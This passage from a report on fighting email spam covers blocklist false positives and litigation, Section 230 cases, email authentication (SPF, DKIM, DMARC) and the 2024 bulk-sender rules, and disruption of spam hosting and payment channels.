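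In five years of litigation, no court examined whether e360 had sent spam. The judges had to accept the complaint's account of the listing as true because Spamhaus had defaulted. They also did not decide whether a US court has power over a foreign blocklist that American companies choose to consult, or whether the First Amendment forbids an order against listing someone. Hamilton wrote that Spamhaus "did not actually block any email" to explain why its staff were unlikely to know how much mail the listing had stopped. The remark is close to the defense that MAPS had wanted a court to endorse, but Hamilton was not deciding whether a publisher is responsible for what its readers do. Under the default, Spamhaus remained liable for interfering with e360's business.

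The $3 award is also a poor measure of what a false listing costs. e360 received so little because it hid its witnesses until it was too late and its owner was not believable. Even the court found that e360 lost three customers because of the listing. An honest sender with good financial records might have recovered much more, if it could afford to sue.

### One false listing in five

Suppose a blocklist operator watches 1,000,000 senders, of whom 2 percent, or 20,000, are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusers and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the 980,000 legitimate senders, so the blocklist contains 19,000 abusers and 4,900 legitimate senders. Despite the low false-positive rate, 20.5 percent of the 23,900 entries are false.

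This happens because legitimate senders outnumber abusers by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces many mistakes. If 10 percent of senders were abusive, fewer than one in twenty of the same detector's entries would be false. If only 0.2 percent were abusive, the operator would list 1,900 abusers and 4,990 innocent senders, and nearly three in four entries would be wrong. Users therefore can't tell how far to trust an entry from the detector's error rate alone.

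Suppose every legitimate sender writes to customers at 1,000 networks. If one network uses the list, the 4,900 falsely listed senders can't reach their customers there, which breaks 4,900 connections. If all 1,000 networks use it, those senders can't reach any of their customers, and 4.9 million connections are broken.

The comparison changes if the networks would otherwise run 1,000 separate detectors, each just as fallible. Each detector would wrongly flag 4,900 senders, which again makes 4.9 million broken connections. But if the errors were independent, about five networks would block an average legitimate sender, and more than 99 percent of legitimate senders would be blocked by at least one. With the shared list, every network blocks the same 4,900 legitimate senders, and the other 975,100 have no trouble.

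Most businesses can tolerate losing half a percent of their recipients but would not survive losing all of them, so the concentrated harm is worse even though the total is the same. Sharing also removes a warning, because five networks that refuse a sender have a reason to check when the other 995 accept it. If all 1,000 copy one entry, their agreement looks like strong evidence but comes from a single judgment. But the victim of a shared mistake needs only one correction, which then reaches every network, while with separate filters it would have to find and persuade five companies.

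Delisting is therefore as important as detection. An operator that removes a false entry after three days instead of thirty prevents 90 percent of the harm without improving its detector.

### What researchers have measured

Spamhaus advertises "extremely low false positives" for the SBL when used with its other data, but doesn't give the actual rate. Outsiders can't easily calculate it because they would need to know independently who is abusive. Researchers have instead measured how much lists agree, how fast they react and how many people share a listed address.

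Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 lists of suspect network addresses every hour from December 2017 to July 2018. The lists came from public sources, paid services and an exchange run by Facebook, and covered six kinds of threat, including spam. For each pair of lists, the researchers calculated the share of one list's addresses that were missing from the other. A few lists overlapped heavily but most did not, and most addresses appeared on only one list. The lists also differed enormously in size. Among the lists of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, one contained more than 361,000 addresses and another 1,572. A second set of data, gathered two years apart from the first set, gave much the same results.

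Operators with different sensors may catch different attackers, as Li and colleagues suggest, so low overlap between lists doesn't prove that they contain errors. But it does rule out refusing only senders that appear on two lists as a way to reduce false refusals. In the example above, where the two lists are independent, a network using this rule would still stop 18,050 abusers and would wrongly refuse only about 25 legitimate senders. Real lists rarely include the same address, so the network would discard most correct entries along with the false ones.

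Paying for data doesn't seem to help much. *A different cup of TI*, a study of commercial threat data, found little overlap between vendors. When two vendors listed the same address, the second did so about a month after the first. The researchers interviewed 14 security professionals who bought such data. These buyers cared less about complete coverage than about saving their analysts' time, which may explain why vendors can sell lists with large gaps.

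A network address can change users well within a month. *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) tracked internet users' machines for two months. More than 60 percent kept a single address throughout, but some of the others changed addresses regularly, typically every 24 hours. If an infected computer changes address after a day, a late entry misses it and blocks the next customer to use the old address. Some operators are slow to remove such entries. *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness* (2023) found that one list of 812 addresses changed by only 3 percent a day, or about 24 entries.

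In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues tried to count the innocent people behind listed addresses. They followed 151 public blocklists for 83 days, over two periods, and found 2.2 million addresses on them. To find addresses that several people used at once, they contacted programs on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and treated an address as shared if two programs with different identities answered from it at the same time. To find addresses that passed from one customer to another, they used 16 months of logs from small measuring devices in homes and offices. If a device's address changed about once a day or more, they treated the surrounding block of 256 addresses as temporary.

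About 60 percent of the blocklists included at least one shared address, and 53 percent included at least one temporary address. A single listing could affect as many as 78 people and last as long as 44 days. The researchers found 29,700 shared and 22,700 temporary addresses, only roughly 1.3 and 1 percent of all the listed addresses they saw. But both counts are probably far too low, because the method missed any shared address without two active BitTorrent users, and the measuring devices were mostly in Europe and North America. Some listings may also have lasted longer than 44 days, since that was the length of the longer collection period.

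Most of these people probably lost access to websites, not email. A home user's mail normally goes out through a provider's server, so a receiver never checks the home address. Ramanathan and colleagues give the example of a man who repeatedly had to prove he was human to Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, because another person at the same address had sent spam. Spamhaus tells website owners not to screen visitors with the PBL, which lists ordinary customers' addresses, and tells mail providers not to block their own users on the basis of CSS. But a publisher can't control how others use its list. APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020) describes a survey of 65 network operators by the same researchers. In it, 70 percent said they typically used a blocklist they had curated themselves, which gives them a chance to remove entries that don't suit their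 purpose.

### Good-faith filtering under Section 230

American law gives filters a defense that Spamhaus never got to use. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects a provider or user of an online service that acts in good faith to restrict material it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". It also protects anyone who gives others the technical means to restrict such material, and this second part doesn't mention good faith. A mail company that refuses spam fits the first part, and a blocklist publisher has a good claim to the second. *Judge Kocoras Cuts Down $11MM Award Against Spamhaus to $27,000*, a post on a law professor's blog, called the Section 230 argument viable but said Spamhaus had lost it in the "procedural quagmire".

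e360 ran into this defense when it sued Comcast, an internet provider, for blocking its mail. In 2008 Judge James Zagel ruled for Comcast under Section 230, and Spamhaus (2011) noted with satisfaction that he had called e360 a spammer in his order. Holomaxx, another bulk mailer, sued Microsoft and Yahoo and lost in 2011 for similar reasons. Balasubramani, in *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, concluded that bulk mailers who sue providers or filtering services face a long road that "should lead to a dead end".

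These rulings matter more than the $3 award because they let a court dismiss a case without deciding whether the filter was right. Under the first part of the law, a sender must give a court reason to believe the provider acted in bad faith, and an honest mistake isn't enough. That protects small networks from ruinous lawsuits, but it also leaves a falsely listed sender with little recourse except the operator's own delisting procedure.

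The protection is weaker between competitors. Malwarebytes, which makes security software, flagged products from its rival Enigma Software as potentially unwanted, and Enigma sued. In 2019 the federal appeals court for the western states held that Section 230 doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's program to harm competition. Harris had accused AOL of a similar motive. A group of rivals that lists another rival would have to expect this accusation and might have to defend its reasons in court.

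### The dispute over Gmail

Google has faced the loudest accusations of bad faith, although Gmail uses the company's own filter and not a shared list. During the 2020 US election, researchers at North Carolina State University signed up for candidates' emails with new accounts at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. They reported in 2022 that the share of messages Gmail sent to spam was about 59 percentage points higher for Republicans than for Democrats. At Outlook and Yahoo, the share was higher for Democrats, by about 20 and 14 points. The researchers said they had no reason to think that any of the companies had done this deliberately.

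The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022. It alleged that Gmail sent nearly all its messages to spam for a few days at the end of each month, when fundraising matters most, and that following Google's advice had not helped. Google replied that its filter responds to users' spam reports and senders' practices regardless of party. It had also offered political campaigns a pilot program that let them bypass the filter, which the RNC had not joined. In August 2023 a federal judge in California dismissed the suit. He said it was a close question whether the RNC had alleged enough to show bad faith, but found that it had not and that Section 230 protected Google. The RNC filed an amended complaint, which he dismissed in July 2024.

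A year later, in August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson took up the complaint in a letter to the head of Google's parent company. He cited reports that Gmail flagged Republican fundraising messages but let similar Democratic ones through. He warned that partisan filtering could break the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that the agency might investigate. Google again said that it applied the same objective signals to everyone. Like the dismissed lawsuit, the letter did not establish that Google filters by party.

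Unequal results don't prove bias by themselves, because the parties may send mail differently. In September 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported data from a company that runs spam traps, which are addresses that no real person uses and that never signed up for mail. Messages from WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, reached those traps far more often than messages from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. A neutral filter would treat the two senders differently. To show bias, a critic would need to compare campaigns with similar mailing lists and complaint rates, and only Google has the complaint data.

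## Email authentication and how large mailbox providers made it compulsory

A blocklist identifies the machine that delivers a message by its network address, so a mistaken or outdated entry can hurt whoever uses that address next. Email authentication ties a message to a domain name, which a company keeps when it changes servers. Engineers introduced SPF, the oldest of the three main standards, in 2003. For about twenty years a sender could ignore all three and still reach most inboxes. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication for bulk mail to their users, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

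### Following a forged message

Suppose a fraudster wants to send Ben a message that appears to come from security@bank.example. He rents a server and registers his own domain, cheapmail.example.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the return address, where error reports go. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the network addresses that may send its mail. Ben's provider checks whether the connecting machine is on the list for the domain in the return address. If the fraudster uses bank.example in the return address, the check fails because the bank hasn't listed his server. So he uses cheapmail.example instead and publishes a list that includes the server. SPF now passes, and Ben's mail program probably won't display the return address.

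Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs the message with a private key and names the domain it is signing for. Ben's provider fetches that domain's public key to verify the signature. The fraudster can't sign as bank.example without the bank's private key, but he can produce a valid signature for cheapmail.example.

DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) compares these results with the "From" line that Ben reads. A message passes if the domain in that line matches a domain that passed either SPF or DKIM, a match known as alignment. Under relaxed alignment, the default, news.bank.example matches bank.example because both belong to the same organization's domain. Strict alignment requires identical names. The fraudster has passed both SPF and DKIM, but only for cheapmail.example, so his message fails DMARC.

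Ben's provider then reads the policy the bank published at _dmarc.bank.example. If the policy is "none", the bank expresses no preference, and the provider treats the message as it otherwise would. "Quarantine" means the bank considers the message suspicious, and the provider usually sends it to the spam folder. "Reject" means the bank regards the failure as clear evidence of misuse and wants the provider to refuse the message. The bank can also ask receivers for regular summaries of the mail that uses its name. It can use these to find forgeries, as well as legitimate services, such as a newsletter company, that it forgot to authorize.

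A domain's DMARC policy is only a request to the receiver. The IETF's current DMARC standard, from May 2026, forbids a receiver to refuse a message solely because the domain has a reject policy. A receiver with no other evidence should quarantine the message instead. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says the domain's policy "generally applies" at Gmail.

### What spammers can still do

A DMARC pass means that the owner of the named domain authorized the message, but the owner may still be a criminal. The IETF standard doesn't cover two tricks that our fraudster could use. He could register bank-alerts.example, set up all three standards correctly and pass every check. He could also keep his own domain in the address and enter "Your Bank" as the sender's display name, which may be all that Ben notices on a phone.

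In practice, authentication hardly separates legitimate mail from fraud. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) compared phishing with clean messages among billions of emails from 2020 and early 2021. The two kinds passed authentication checks at only slightly different rates, and the results were the least useful of the features the researchers tried for telling them apart. Authentication does let a mailbox provider judge a domain by its past mail. If nobody else can send as bank.example, a bad record can't be the work of an impostor.

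Careless setup weakens SPF. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) examined 12.8 million domains in 2023. Of those with an SPF record, 34.7 percent allowed more than 100,000 network addresses to send their mail, mostly because the owner had authorized the whole address range of a hosting or email company. Someone else who can send from that company's machines may then be able to pass SPF as the domain's owner. Thirty-nine domains had explicitly authorized every address on the internet.

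Czybik and colleagues also found errors in 2.9 percent of the records. Some came from bad advice. The hosting company Bluehost recommended a record that needed 14 lookups, although the standard allows only ten, and 68,347 domains had included it. The researchers sent operators 111,951 emails about their errors. Two weeks later, 3.3 percent of the errors were gone. Many emails bounced, and two weeks is a short time, but a free, specific warning evidently wasn't enough to make most operators act.

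### Twenty years of asking

In April 2003, during the week of a Federal Trade Commission forum on spam, AOL, Microsoft and Yahoo announced that they would fight spam together. They had about 230 million mail accounts between them. In an article carried by Datamation, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the alliance "just a press release and marketing" and said the proof would be in what happened next. He thought every technical solution was flawed and that only law could solve the problem. An anonymous expert on spam software said the three companies were themselves major sources of spam and could fix that for a few million dollars a year.

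Schneier's doubts about the alliance were justified for a long time. Its members didn't require anyone to authenticate, and Yahoo soon backed a design that used signatures, while Microsoft backed one that used lists of addresses. He was also right that authentication wouldn't end spam. But mailbox providers eventually made most large senders authenticate by setting their own rule, without a law requiring it.

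DMARC began in January 2012 as a project of Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, AOL, PayPal and several other companies. Criminals constantly forged PayPal's name, so it had already arranged privately for Yahoo and Google to refuse the forgeries. With DMARC, a published policy did the same job without a separate agreement between each sender and each receiver. The companies didn't wait for a standards body to approve it. *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) dates DMARC's move to the IETF's formal standards track to May 20, 2026, more than two years after the largest receivers had made it compulsory.

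The designers had been thinking mainly of banks and other businesses, whose mail goes directly to customers. In April 2014 Yahoo published a reject policy for yahoo.com, the domain of its ordinary users, whose addresses spammers had been forging. John Levine described the damage in *Yahoo breaks every mailing list in the world including the IETF's* (2014), a post to the IETF's discussion list.

When a Yahoo user posts to a mailing list, the list sends the message to the other subscribers, usually from its own server and with its own return address. SPF then passes for the list's domain, which doesn't match yahoo.com in the "From" line. Many lists also add a footer or a subject tag, which can invalidate Yahoo's DKIM signature. When that happens, the message fails DMARC, and Gmail or Hotmail may refuse it because Yahoo has asked them to. List software treats repeated refusals as a sign that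 an address no longer works. As Levine pointed out, the lists were therefore likely to drop Gmail and Hotmail subscribers who had done nothing wrong.

Crocker (2014), a longtime email engineer, told network operators that this was "a very conscious policy decision" by Yahoo and that he believed the company fully understood the effects. Yahoo stopped forgeries of its users' addresses, but volunteers who ran mailing lists had to repair the damage by replacing the author's address in the "From" line with one at the list's own domain. That makes it harder to see who wrote a message or to reply only to that person.

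The IETF standard now advises against a reject policy for domains whose users post to mailing lists. It also acknowledges that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that its advice probably won't change that. The IETF can recommend good practice but can't enforce it, so Yahoo didn't need anyone's permission to adopt a reject policy.

Requiring email authentication worked quickly where one authority controlled all the senders. In October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian federal agencies to adopt it and to set a DMARC reject policy within a year. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), which compares national rules, reports that DMARC adoption among the agencies rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent in eighteen months, and later to over 99 percent. Fewer than one in twenty of the million most popular websites had a DMARC record when the order came out.

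### The rules of 2024 and 2025

Google and Yahoo announced new requirements in October 2023, which took effect in February 2024. Google explained in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that many bulk senders didn't secure their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them.

Google defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. It counts mail from all of a company's subdomains together, and a sender that reaches the limit once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. These senders must use both SPF and DKIM, align at least one of them with the "From" line, and publish a DMARC record. The DMARC policy may be "none", which requests no action against mail that fails the check. Bulk senders should also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent, and must never let it reach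 0.3 percent. Marketing messages need a one-click way to unsubscribe.

The penalty depends on which requirement a sender fails. Mail that lacks SPF or DKIM, or fails alignment, may go to spam or be delayed or refused with an error code. A sender with too many spam reports, or without one-click unsubscribe, loses Google's help with delivery problems. Google lists the same penalty for a missing DMARC record, but also has an error code for delaying such mail.

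Google phased in enforcement. According to the security company Proofpoint, Google began rejecting some mail in April 2024, and Microsoft started enforcing its own bulk-sender rules at outlook.com, hotmail.com and live.com on May 5, 2025. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025. Proofpoint expected it to refuse all mail that broke the rules, but Google described the change more mildly, as disruptions that include temporary and permanent rejections.

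Senders below the threshold may also have to comply. Marcel Becker, who works in product management at Yahoo, told the email company Mailgun that someone who sends 4,999 messages still has to, because anyone sending the same email to many people is a bulk sender.

### The adoption curve

Researchers can measure SPF and DMARC adoption because domain owners publish these records publicly. DKIM is harder to count because researchers need a label from an actual message to find the key. Czybik and colleagues gathered earlier scans and added their own. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) also recorded what each policy specified. Recent figures appear in Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* and in two reports from email security companies, EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) and Chenard's *The State of DMARC 2026* (2026).

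In the table, a domain counts as enforcing DMARC if its policy is quarantine or reject. All percentages are shares of the whole sample, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Date | Sample of popular domains | SPF | DMARC | Enforcing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 million | 36.7% | 0.5% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2015 | 1 million | 42.2% | 1.0% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
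| October 2017 | 1 million | 49.3% | 4.6% | 1.0% | Hu and Wang |
| 2020 | 2 million | 50.7% | 11.5% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| 2022 | 1 million | 54.1% | 11.9% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 1 million | 60.2% | 22.6% | – | Czybik and colleagues |
| Early 2026 | 1.8 million | – | 52.1% | 22.9% | EasyDMARC |
| July 2026 | 1 million | about 62% | about 46% | about 22% | Berezin |
| August 2026 | 100,000 | – | 58.1% | 37.2% | Chenard |

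Measured adoption depends heavily on which domains are sampled, because owners of busy sites are more likely to set up authentication. In February 2026 another vendor, DMARCguard, found DMARC records at 30.4 percent of 5.5 million domains, and it cites a scan of 73.3 million domains that found them at only 14.9 percent. SPF follows the same pattern. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) checked 251 million domains and found SPF records at 31.37 percent. Many domains in such large samples are not used to send email.

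Raw counts over time can mislead too. *DMARC policy growth 2020 through 2025* (2026) describes surges of up to millions of records in a quarter. Often, most of those records disappeared within a few more quarters. Some surges came from a registrar publishing policies for all its domains at once, or from one large operator publishing them for tens of thousands of routers and switches.

SPF adoption grew by a few points a year and has nearly leveled off. DMARC took more than a decade to reach about a quarter of the top million domains, then roughly doubled its share in three years. In one EasyDMARC sample, DMARC adoption rose from 29.1 percent in 2023 to 47.7 percent in 2025 and 52.1 percent in 2026, so most of the growth came in the two years around the new rules.

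Enforcement has lagged behind adoption. Only 46.9 percent of the domains with a DMARC record in Berezin's scan enforce it, and that share fell by 0.44 percentage points in the month before his July snapshot. The most common record, used by 58,064 domains, sets the policy to "none" and gives no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains use the same text without the final semicolon. Together these make up about a fifth of all the DMARC records he found, and they neither block forged mail nor provide the owner with reports of it. Berezin concludes that many owners did only what the 2024 rules required.

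Large companies have gone further. EasyDMARC found records at 95 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and enforcement at more than 80 percent. These companies have well-known names to protect and staff to do the work.

### The providers' own figures

Google has reported large drops in unauthenticated mail. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail cut unauthenticated messages by 75 percent, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). After the bulk-sender rules, Google reported a further 65 percent reduction, or 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. It also said that 50 percent more bulk senders were following good security practices. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats these numbers and adds Valimail's own count of 2.5 million domains that set up authentication or DMARC in the first sixty days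 of 2024. Valimail sells DMARC services, so it has a reason to welcome the rules.

Google's figures measure compliance, not how much fraud the rules prevented. A spammer who authenticates his own domain is no longer counted in the unauthenticated total, but he can keep sending spam. The reduction is also modest beside Gmail's other filtering. A drop of 265 billion messages over a year is about 725 million a day. Even if all of them had been spam, that would equal about 5 percent of the nearly 15 billion unwanted messages Gmail says it blocks daily.

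### Why the curve was slow and then steep

Email authentication suffers from free-riding. The sender does the work, but much of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise receive forgeries and to the companies that would have to filter them.

Suppose an online shop earns $200,000 a year from its emails, 40 percent of it from customers with Gmail addresses. Authentication costs $5,000 in staff time, mostly to find every outside service that sends mail in the shop's name. It saves $1,000 a year in handling complaints about forged messages, so the work takes five years to pay for itself, and a busy manager puts it off. If Gmail starts refusing unauthenticated mail, the shop stands to lose $80,000 a year, and the same work pays for itself in about three weeks. Every other mailbox provider benefits too, because the shop now authenticates all its mail.

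A small provider can't produce this result. If its users bring in half a percent of the shop's revenue, the shop risks losing only $1,000 a year when the provider refuses its mail. The provider's users would stop getting their receipts and might move to another provider that still delivered them.

Even the largest providers had to wait before they could safely refuse unauthenticated mail. When Hu and Wang scanned the top million domains in 2017, only 45 percent had a valid SPF record, so a provider that refused mail from the rest would have lost a great deal of legitimate mail. Most providers preferred to deliver it. In Hu and Wang's experiments, forged messages could reach the inbox at 33 of 35 popular mail services under the right conditions, and only nine services ever displayed a warning. Senders therefore had little reason to authenticate, and as long as they didn't, refusing unauthenticated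 mail would still block many legitimate messages. Google first asked all senders for some authentication. Once most mail complied, it could demand more from bulk senders at less risk to its own users.

Acting with Yahoo also helped, because when two large rivals make the same demand in the same month, each has less reason to worry that annoyed users will switch to the other. Such a joint move could look like a group boycott, but each company had reason to want authenticated mail whatever the other did.

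The example also shows why enforcement stalled. Publishing a policy of "none" takes one line of text and meets Google's requirement. A shop that moves to a reject policy gets nothing more from Google, and its own invoices may be rejected if it has overlooked a service that sends them. The federal agencies went further because their order required them to.

The 2024 rules can't explain the whole rise in DMARC use. Adoption among the top million sites grew from 11.9 percent in 2022 to 22.6 percent in May 2023, several months before Google and Yahoo announced the rules. Part of that increase may reflect different lists of popular sites, but Czybik and colleagues attribute the growth to recommendations by large email providers. Site owners may have followed those recommendations partly because they expected them to become requirements.

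### M3AAWG

The Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG) gave the industry a place to work out such changes. Its members include mailbox providers and companies whose business is sending bulk mail. It holds meetings and writes guidance, but it can't order its members to do anything. The IETF's DMARC standard refers readers to M3AAWG's advice on when to refuse mail after an SPF failure, and Google timed the release of its 2024 figures to one of the group's meetings. M3AAWG could help senders understand and prepare for the rules, but the threat of enforcement came from the providers.

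In February 2024, at its 60th meeting, M3AAWG set up a committee on AI. According to CableLabs (2024), the cable industry's research organization and a co-chair of the committee, the group would study how abusers use AI for spam, phishing, fraud and harassment, and recommend countermeasures. It would also follow and try to influence AI policy, write guidance on securing AI systems, and look for ways to use AI against abuse. The tasks did not include exchanging data on individual abusers. The committee approached the problem mainly from the position of those who receive abuse, because that was where its members had experience.

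### Do the rules favor large firms?

People who run their own mail servers complain that large providers have made email harder for everyone else. According to Berezin, the share of popular mail-accepting domains that run their own servers fell from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent by July 2026. Google's and Microsoft's business services now receive mail for 38.6 percent of these domains, while the next largest named provider has 1.9 percent.

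The move to large providers began before the bulk-sender rules. Another researcher, commenting on Berezin's article, had found that Google and Microsoft handled email for about a quarter of popular domains in 2019, and their share has since risen by around two points a year. Many businesses have presumably moved because running a mail server is tedious. The authentication standards are open and free, and a family or small club that sends a few dozen messages a day is far below the bulk threshold.

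Small operators have a stronger case when they complain about judgments they can't see or contest. Sean Kamath, who runs servers for his family, commented on the same article that Google usually marked his mail as spam and that Hotmail claimed he was on a blocklist. He had held off on moving his DMARC policy to quarantine because he feared it would make things worse. Berezin replied that Hotmail's message almost always refers to Microsoft's internal list and that requests for removal sometimes get no answer. Authentication would not solve Kamath's problem, because a receiver can verify who he is and still distrust his server.

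Google also requires forwarded and mailing list messages to carry ARC headers, which record the checks a message passed before somebody forwarded it. The IETF standard describes ARC as a prominent attempt to repair mailing lists but says that no such method has become widely used. A large email company can adapt to such a requirement quickly, while a volunteer may have to wait for somebody else to update the software.

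The requirement to authenticate therefore seems fair to small senders, and it also gives them some protection against forgery. But Google can add a requirement or change a threshold without the consent of the people it affects, who have no similar power over Google.

### Labels for AI-made media

Labels for AI-made media so far resemble DMARC before 2024. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for attaching a signed record of origin to an image or video, much as DKIM attaches a signature to an email. Some large producers have adopted it. OpenAI adds these records to the images and videos it generates, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, add them to photographs. The platforms where people see the media have been slower. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labeled video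 from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any notice that it was artificial. As in email, the producer does the signing and the viewer benefits, but platforms can't easily copy Gmail by refusing unsigned media. Most genuine photographs have no record of origin, so this would block far more honest users than deceivers, and a deceiver can remove the record or use a model that never adds one. From January 2027, a California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to detect these records and disclose them to users, but it doesn't require them to refuse media without one.

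## Cutting off spammers' hosts and payments, and what the law added

Blocklists and authentication help a receiver decide what to do with a message that has already been sent, but they leave spammers with their servers and income. From 2004 onward, network companies, banks, brand owners and governments went after those servers and that income, and researchers measured some of the results.

### The disconnection of McColo

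McColo was a small hosting company with servers in San Jose, California. By 2008 spammers relied heavily on botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely. The infected machines were scattered around the world, but the servers that controlled six major botnets were at McColo (Clayton 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Disconnecting one company could therefore stop spam from a huge number of machines that nobody could have cleaned up one by one.

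Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing. The Washington Post investigated the company using evidence from security researchers, then showed its findings to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on November 11, 2008. In *Another one bytes the dust*, Spamhaus complained that it and others had warned about McColo for several years, and that only a large joint effort including the press seemed able to force such a host offline.

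Spam fell at once. *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008) reported a drop of about 66 percent at the email security firm IronPort, Google's *2008: The year in spam* (2009) put it at 70 percent, and Spamhaus saw about 60 percent. Other reports ranged from 5 to 90 percent. Spamhaus attributed the low figures to measurements at companies that already refused connections from listed addresses. These companies had never counted most botnet spam, so they saw little change when it stopped.

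Clayton's data from a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers fit this explanation. Mail that the provider refused because of a blocklist fell proportionally more than spam overall. Mail to addresses that didn't exist dropped from as many as 900,000 messages a day to about 50,000. The disconnection had mostly removed the spam that was easiest to stop, so it saved server capacity but did less for people reading their mail.

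McColo got back online for a few hours on November 15 through a reseller of the Telia network, and its botnets started sending spam again until Telia cut the connection. The botnets' operators then moved elsewhere. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam had returned to its old volume by the second half of March 2009, and suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets and avoiding dependence on a single host.

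Later disconnections reduced spam for less time. In 2009, a US court took another hosting company, 3FN, offline at the FTC's request, and spam recovered in less than a month. After a third host, Real Host, went offline, spam recovered in two days. Defenders then attacked the botnets themselves, with little more success. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) found that spam in early 2010 was 6 percent higher than a year before, despite action against several large botnets, because spammers could buy or rent another.

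### One sale in 12 million messages

Spammers could afford to keep rebuilding only if enough people bought what they advertised. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated the Storm botnet to measure how many did. They ran eight infected machines that relayed instructions from Storm's operators to the computers sending the spam. They changed the links in those instructions so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy, which showed an error message at checkout. The researchers sent no spam themselves, and recipients would have received much the same messages anyway.

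Over 26 days the botnet tried to send almost 350 million of these pharmacy messages. Receiving servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to buy something. That is one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The orders came to $2,731.88.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that they had intercepted about 1.5 percent of Storm's activity, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day. If it had run continuously, it would have earned about $3.5 million a year, and the spammer would probably have kept half of that as commission. But hiring a botnet at the usual price of just under $80 per million messages would have cost more than $25,000 for those 28 sales. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably advertising the pharmacy for their own profit.

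They warned against applying these rates to other campaigns, and 28 buyers is a very small sample. But if the estimate is roughly right, the margins were thin enough that a modest loss of revenue would have hurt the spammers.

### Thirteen banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business where disruption would do the most damage. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and identified the sites that sold drugs, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software. Most belonged to affiliate programs, businesses that ran the online shops and paid spammers a commission on each sale. The researchers then bought from the shops to see who handled the payments.

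In a card purchase, the card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, passes the payment from the customer's bank to the seller's bank. A shop therefore needs a merchant account at a bank willing to take its business. The researchers got transaction details for 76 purchases, all handled by just 13 banks. Three of those banks served the programs behind more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. That figure assumes every site in a program used the same bank, which was true of nearly all the test purchases.

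Domain registration was concentrated too. A single company had registered almost 40 percent of the advertised domains. But a spammer could replace a domain for about a dollar, and a server almost as easily. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted such customers. Over the next four months many programs switched banks, but only one bank appeared that the researchers hadn't already identified.

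### What closing the accounts did

Brand owners and card networks soon tested the idea. When a site sold counterfeits of a company's products, the company would buy something there, or have someone else do so, and report the sale to the card network. The network traced the seller's bank and warned it. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that the bank could contest the complaint, but otherwise had to stop such sales or pay escalating fines. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011. Around the same time, brand owners and payment companies agreed on a faster complaints process in negotiations that involved the White House's intellectual property enforcement coordinator. Microsoft began filing complaints that November, according to Savage (2013).

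In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 affiliate programs for two years, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling counterfeit software. They placed 429 successful orders and obtained data on when brand owners had complained. In all but a handful of cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from a program that had stopped using an account.

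| Accounts that went out of use | Number | Next order used the same bank | Next order used a different bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Drugs, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints usually made a program change banks. Banks hold back part of a risky seller's revenue in case customers demand refunds, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million. But most programs found another bank, and drug sellers who received a complaint were no more likely to stop taking orders than those who didn't.

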